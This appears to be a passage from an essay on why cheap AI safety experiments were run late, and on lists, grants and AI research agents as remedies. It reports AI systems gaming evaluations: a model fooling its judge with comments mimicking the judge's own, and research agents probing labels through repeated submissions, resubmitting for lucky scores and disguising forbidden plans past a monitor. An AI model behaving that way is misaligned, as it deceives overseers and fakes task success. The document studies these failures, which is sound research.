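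The original proposal was to train models through debate, and good evidence on that came only in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's own. Its best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with one, and 77.3 when training used the true answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training went on, whereas accuracy without one fell. The method worked only when the critic had a word limit, because otherwise the critic won by writing at great length.

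#### Now or later?

The choice between testing now and waiting for a better model can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that an effect is real, q the chance that today's model would show it if it is, c the cost of the test, and V the value of a positive result today. A later result is worth only a fraction d as much, and later costs shrink by the same fraction. Suppose that a better model would certainly show a real effect, and that researchers would repeat a failed test on it. Testing now is then the better choice if

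p × q × [(1 − d)V + dc] > c

The first term in the brackets is what researchers lose by learning the answer late, and the second is the later test they can skip if an early one succeeds.

If a test costs 1 unit, with V = 100, p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, testing now is better than waiting when today's model has more than about a 10 per cent chance of showing the effect. If the same test cost 20 units, waiting would be better even if today's model were certain to show the effect. Uncertainty about the model is therefore a good reason to postpone a large study, but seldom a very cheap one.

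The formula gives no value to null results, which makes waiting look better than it is for a decisive experiment. It also assumes that an early failure would not discourage anyone and that an early success would hold on later models, although the effect of alignment midtraining mostly faded in OpenAI's realistic tests.

For debate between language models in 2020, q was probably close to zero. For the CoinRun experiment, q was high from the start, because ordinary agents from 2018 onwards could play the game well enough to show the problem.

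### The price of people

Many experiments look cheaper than they are if you count only the computing costs. Fine-tuning the models for a careful study of emergent misalignment costs about $640, but three months of work by a researcher paid $150,000 a year costs another $37,500, which brings the total to nearly sixty times the computing cost.

Experiments with people need even more labour. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of judges' time, which at $20 an hour would cost as much as 10,000 H100 hours. Michael and colleagues had 19 people debating and judging from February to August 2023. One of the team says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of the university's debate team. ESSEC Metalab notes that debates in 2019 required human experts, which was expensive and inefficient, and that language models have since removed that requirement.

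The skill and supervision an experiment needs are harder to estimate. A beginner can fine-tune a model in an afternoon, but may need an experienced colleague to say whether a null result means that there is no effect or that the code has a bug, and such colleagues have little time to spare.

But nearly all research needs this hidden labour. A group that skips a three-month test usually spends the three months on something else, with the same salaries and supervisor. Hidden labour explains a delay only if the test needed more of it than the projects people chose instead. The CRASH trial of steroids did need more, and so to a lesser extent did the human debates, but moving the coin in CoinRun hardly did.

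### Which delays survive

The objections remove some delays and leave others almost untouched.

| Experiment | Objection that matters most | What is left of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial recombination | Luck, since one strain in twenty worked | Much of the 38 years from 1908, but perhaps none of the delay from the 1930s |
| Parity violation | None is strong | Five or six years |
| Magnesium diboride | Selection among thousands of compounds | Little for this compound, but decades for a broad survey |
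| Steroids for head injury | Cost of a very large trial | Some years, though the trial was never cheap |
| Fingerprint accuracy | None is strong | Decades |
| Moving the coin in CoinRun | Hindsight, which the 2019 proposals mostly answer | 17 to 20 months |
| Emergent misalignment | Selection, and nobody expected it | Little for insecure code, but up to 18 months for routine checks after fine-tuning |
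| Debate between people | Labour, and discouraging early results | Perhaps three or four years |
| Debate between language models | Models were too weak | A few months |
| OpenAI's missing sycophancy test | An older test might have missed the problem | At least 11 months |

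## Do public lists, targeted funding and AI research agents get such experiments run?

A public list of wanted tests should help if researchers leave cheap tests undone because they haven't thought of them, money should help if the work brings them no reward, and AI agents that run experiments should help if they have no time. People have tried all three in AI safety, and the results are evidence about what caused the delays.

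### Lists of wanted experiments

Public lists have a mixed record. Researchers have tested at least three of Hubinger's five ideas in some form, and a small team took up Turner's within months, but no one has published a full-scale version of Greenblatt's training runs.

These lists differ mainly in who could act on them. A student could move the coin in CoinRun and a small team could do Turner's experiment, but only a company could do Greenblatt's. Three lists are too few to prove anything, but a list seems to get experiments run when its readers already have the means to run them. Even then, the idea may not come from the list, since two members of the CoinRun team had theirs on their own.

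Medicine has a more organised way of making such lists. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important questions about a condition, after checking that existing research has not answered them. An agreed ranking shows funders that many people want the answers, which a list on one researcher's blog can't do, but neither kind of list obliges anyone to do the work.

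Some lists now come with funding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes research the company would like to see, such as training a model to defend computer systems without making it much better at attacking them. The company offers up to $50,000 in credit for Tinker, its model-training service. That would pay for about 1,500 runs at $32 each, the price of fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. But researchers' time costs far more than computing in studies like that one, and the credit covers only the computing.

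### Money and people

Larger grants can pay salaries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025. In February 2026 the UK government announced the fund's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It offers up to £1 million per project, and the average is about £450,000.

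That is enough for more than a dozen studies like the one on emergent misalignment. A grant this large suits a team with a plan for a year or two, and someone with an idea for a two-week test is unlikely to apply for it. It could still help indirectly, by paying people who then have two weeks free to run such a test. The grants are less than a year old, so most of their results are still to come.

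Fellowships give newcomers a small project and an experienced supervisor. The CoinRun study came out of AI Safety Camp, and the two main studies of AI research agents came partly out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Like Lederberg in 1946, fellows have little to lose if a test finds nothing. The supervisor may matter as much as the money, because beginners often need help to interpret a null result. But these are remembered successes, and a fair assessment would also count the fellowships that produced little.

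The software company AE Studio deliberately looks for neglected ideas. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that about 15 full-time staff do this work and lists three papers. One describes an attempt to make models more honest by training them to represent themselves and others in similar ways. Another reports what language models write about having experiences.

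Three papers are a modest output for 15 people, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. The company prefers methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which gives developers a reason to adopt them. That preference would probably rule out many of the machine learning experiments that were run late. For example, checking a saliency map against a random network doesn't make any model more capable, and the most likely benefit is learning that a popular tool doesn't work.

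### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Using AI agents is a direct way to reduce labour costs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

The researchers used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, but it could learn only from the teacher's often mistaken labels. They scored each method by

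gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and a student trained on correct labels would score 80, a student that reaches 75 has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 0.97. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

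The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could find a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was usually right, which let them ignore the teacher.

The best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data. Another method did well on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly, but the result suggests that discoveries on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

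### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The follow-up was broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, the process ran as follows:

1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, each read the survey and the results so far, then choose a method.
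3. The agent writes a short paper explaining the method. It cannot change the paper after seeing the result.
4. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test questions or copies the answers of a stronger model.
5. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a somewhat more powerful chip than the H100.
6. A separate program tests the trained model and returns only total scores, which the agent shares with the others before starting again.

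This continues until the scores stop improving, for up to 48 hours. The agents know which three to five benchmarks they are trying to score higher on, but never see the test questions. Another benchmark stays secret until the end.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.577 to 0.8 on a test of whether it sticks to its sources has closed 53 per cent of the gap. The program combines the shares from n benchmarks using a geometric mean, the nth root of their product. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. This matters because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

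An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results for each failure and the size of the larger model on which the team repeated the training.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games the measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% | 4.5 times |
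| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive steps for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
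| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The agents' winning method for deception trained the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct a prompt that gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, but carry on if the prompt gave Canberra. Training it just to ignore added text might have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions too.

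The researchers then ran the same method on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which is 4.5 times as large, and it again made the model less deceptive on the secret benchmark. In all ten cases the top method beat the untrained model there, and the improvement held on the larger model. The trained models also did better in nearly all the Petri tests, in which another AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

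In separate week-long runs, teams of 12 agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the methods work only on tiny models, though these runs optimised the Petri score directly.

#### The comparison with researchers

The team also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

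The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error were three points, the best would still look about eight points better than average. Results on the secret benchmark show that the improvements were not just luck, but they don't remove the agents' advantage.

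Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. But the agents' average includes only the best methods from several runs, while the researchers' average includes every human idea. The agents' method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

A fairer question is whether a researcher's idea helps the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets did about equally well. In the April study, though, giving each agent a different broad direction had helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues tried that with five human ideas for jailbreaks, the agents started with more varied methods, but they converged within about 20 attempts and did no better. The later result comes from more runs and deserves more weight, at least for problems with a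 large published literature.

#### What the methods damaged

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but the check was weak. It could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but ten falls out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. (Some of the ten share a starting model, so the true odds are somewhat less extreme.)

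Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The paper's first version also said that the methods preserved general capability, but the later version says they "largely" preserved it and drops "Reliably" from the title.

A second monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had imitated the benchmarks' format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a winning method. Cheating by Opus 4.8 is easier to catch because the model tends to mention it in its written reasoning, which later models may not do.

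### The price of a tested idea

An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or a little over $6 for each of 150 methods. Half an hour of training and up to half an hour of testing might add $3 per method in chip time. Each tested idea then costs around $10, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time on one untested idea.

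This leaves out the work of the people who built the system and chose the benchmarks. They read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. But they do that work once, and Anthropic has published the code for others to use.

Outsiders are already running small experiments of this kind. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol one chip and 12 hours to restore safety training that had been removed from a Gemma model. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, and the experimenters kept another 337 for a single final test.

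Cheap labour could also make broad, unpromising surveys worth trying, like the one nobody made of chemical compounds before 2001. If agents needed four hours for each of a thousand fine-tuning experiments like the one on insecure code, their fees would add $16,000 to the cost of the training. Ten agents would finish in about 17 days, compared with two years for one person. If such surveys were practical, the objection that a researcher could not have known which test to pick would be much weaker.

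Agents also have no careers to protect. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, whereas agents record every failed attempt by default. Writing down a null result therefore takes no extra work. But the people who decide what the agents work on still need publications, and somebody has to read the records.

### Questions without a score

Chen and colleagues' agents started with a named failure and several ways to measure it. In the autumn of 2024 there was no benchmark for emergent misalignment, so nothing would have directed a system like this to look for it. The researchers list unknown failures as a limitation, and suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations.

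The agents also stayed close to what people had already published. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a technique from 2023. When the researchers required more unusual methods, the result was much safer in the power-seeking tests but worse in the sycophancy tests. Agents can therefore be pushed to try less obvious methods, but there are only two such runs, and people set the question in both.

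Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that large gaps remain in how well the company's models choose goals, but gives a reason to expect progress. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

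These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which made it easier for the models to do better. The test also concerned the next step in an investigation that someone had already started. Anthropic argues that "research taste" may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, and that most progress comes from routine trial and error anyway. The second argument is stronger for cheap tests, because moving a coin or randomising a network's weights takes little taste once someone has asked for it. But it took years for anyone to ask for several of the late experiments.

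#### Evidence that nobody can grade

Some questions in AI safety have no agreed measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI agents to research these questions could produce convincing but wrong conclusions, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers' scepticism is notable because their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, also funds alignment research.

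Their main concern is the final judgement that a new model is safe to use. Developers can't find out by letting it loose where it could do serious harm, so they have to combine many indirect tests. Suppose that five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all five share a mistaken assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 per cent, thousands of times higher. Copies of one AI model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so adding more agents may add less evidence than it seems to.

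Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Agents can also make odd mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the same problem seriously in a 2025 essay but was more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Conceptual work is harder to judge because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. But agents could first do a lot of experimental work on better ways of checking AI output, and those methods could then help people judge conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar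 distinction and considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI.

Both views can be right, because they concern different tasks. Most of the AI safety experiments that were run late had results that anyone could interpret, such as how often an agent ignored the coin. AI research agents could have run them without raising Bowkis and colleagues' main worry, which applies to deciding what many such results imply about an unreleased model.

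### Getting into a company's models

AI research agents do not give outsiders access to a company's unreleased models, which the most striking part of the August study required. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent.

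Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, while Anthropic's normal training has many other aims. The result still suggests that a company could test alignment methods on its own models in days. Greenblatt's proposed runs would need much more computing power, which agents don't make cheaper.

After a good result, a company still has to build the method into the models people use. Wen and colleagues note that the company must ask whether the method runs efficiently on its hardware and fits its existing systems, which benchmark scores don't measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent could run that test too, but each attempt would take far longer than half an hour on one chip.
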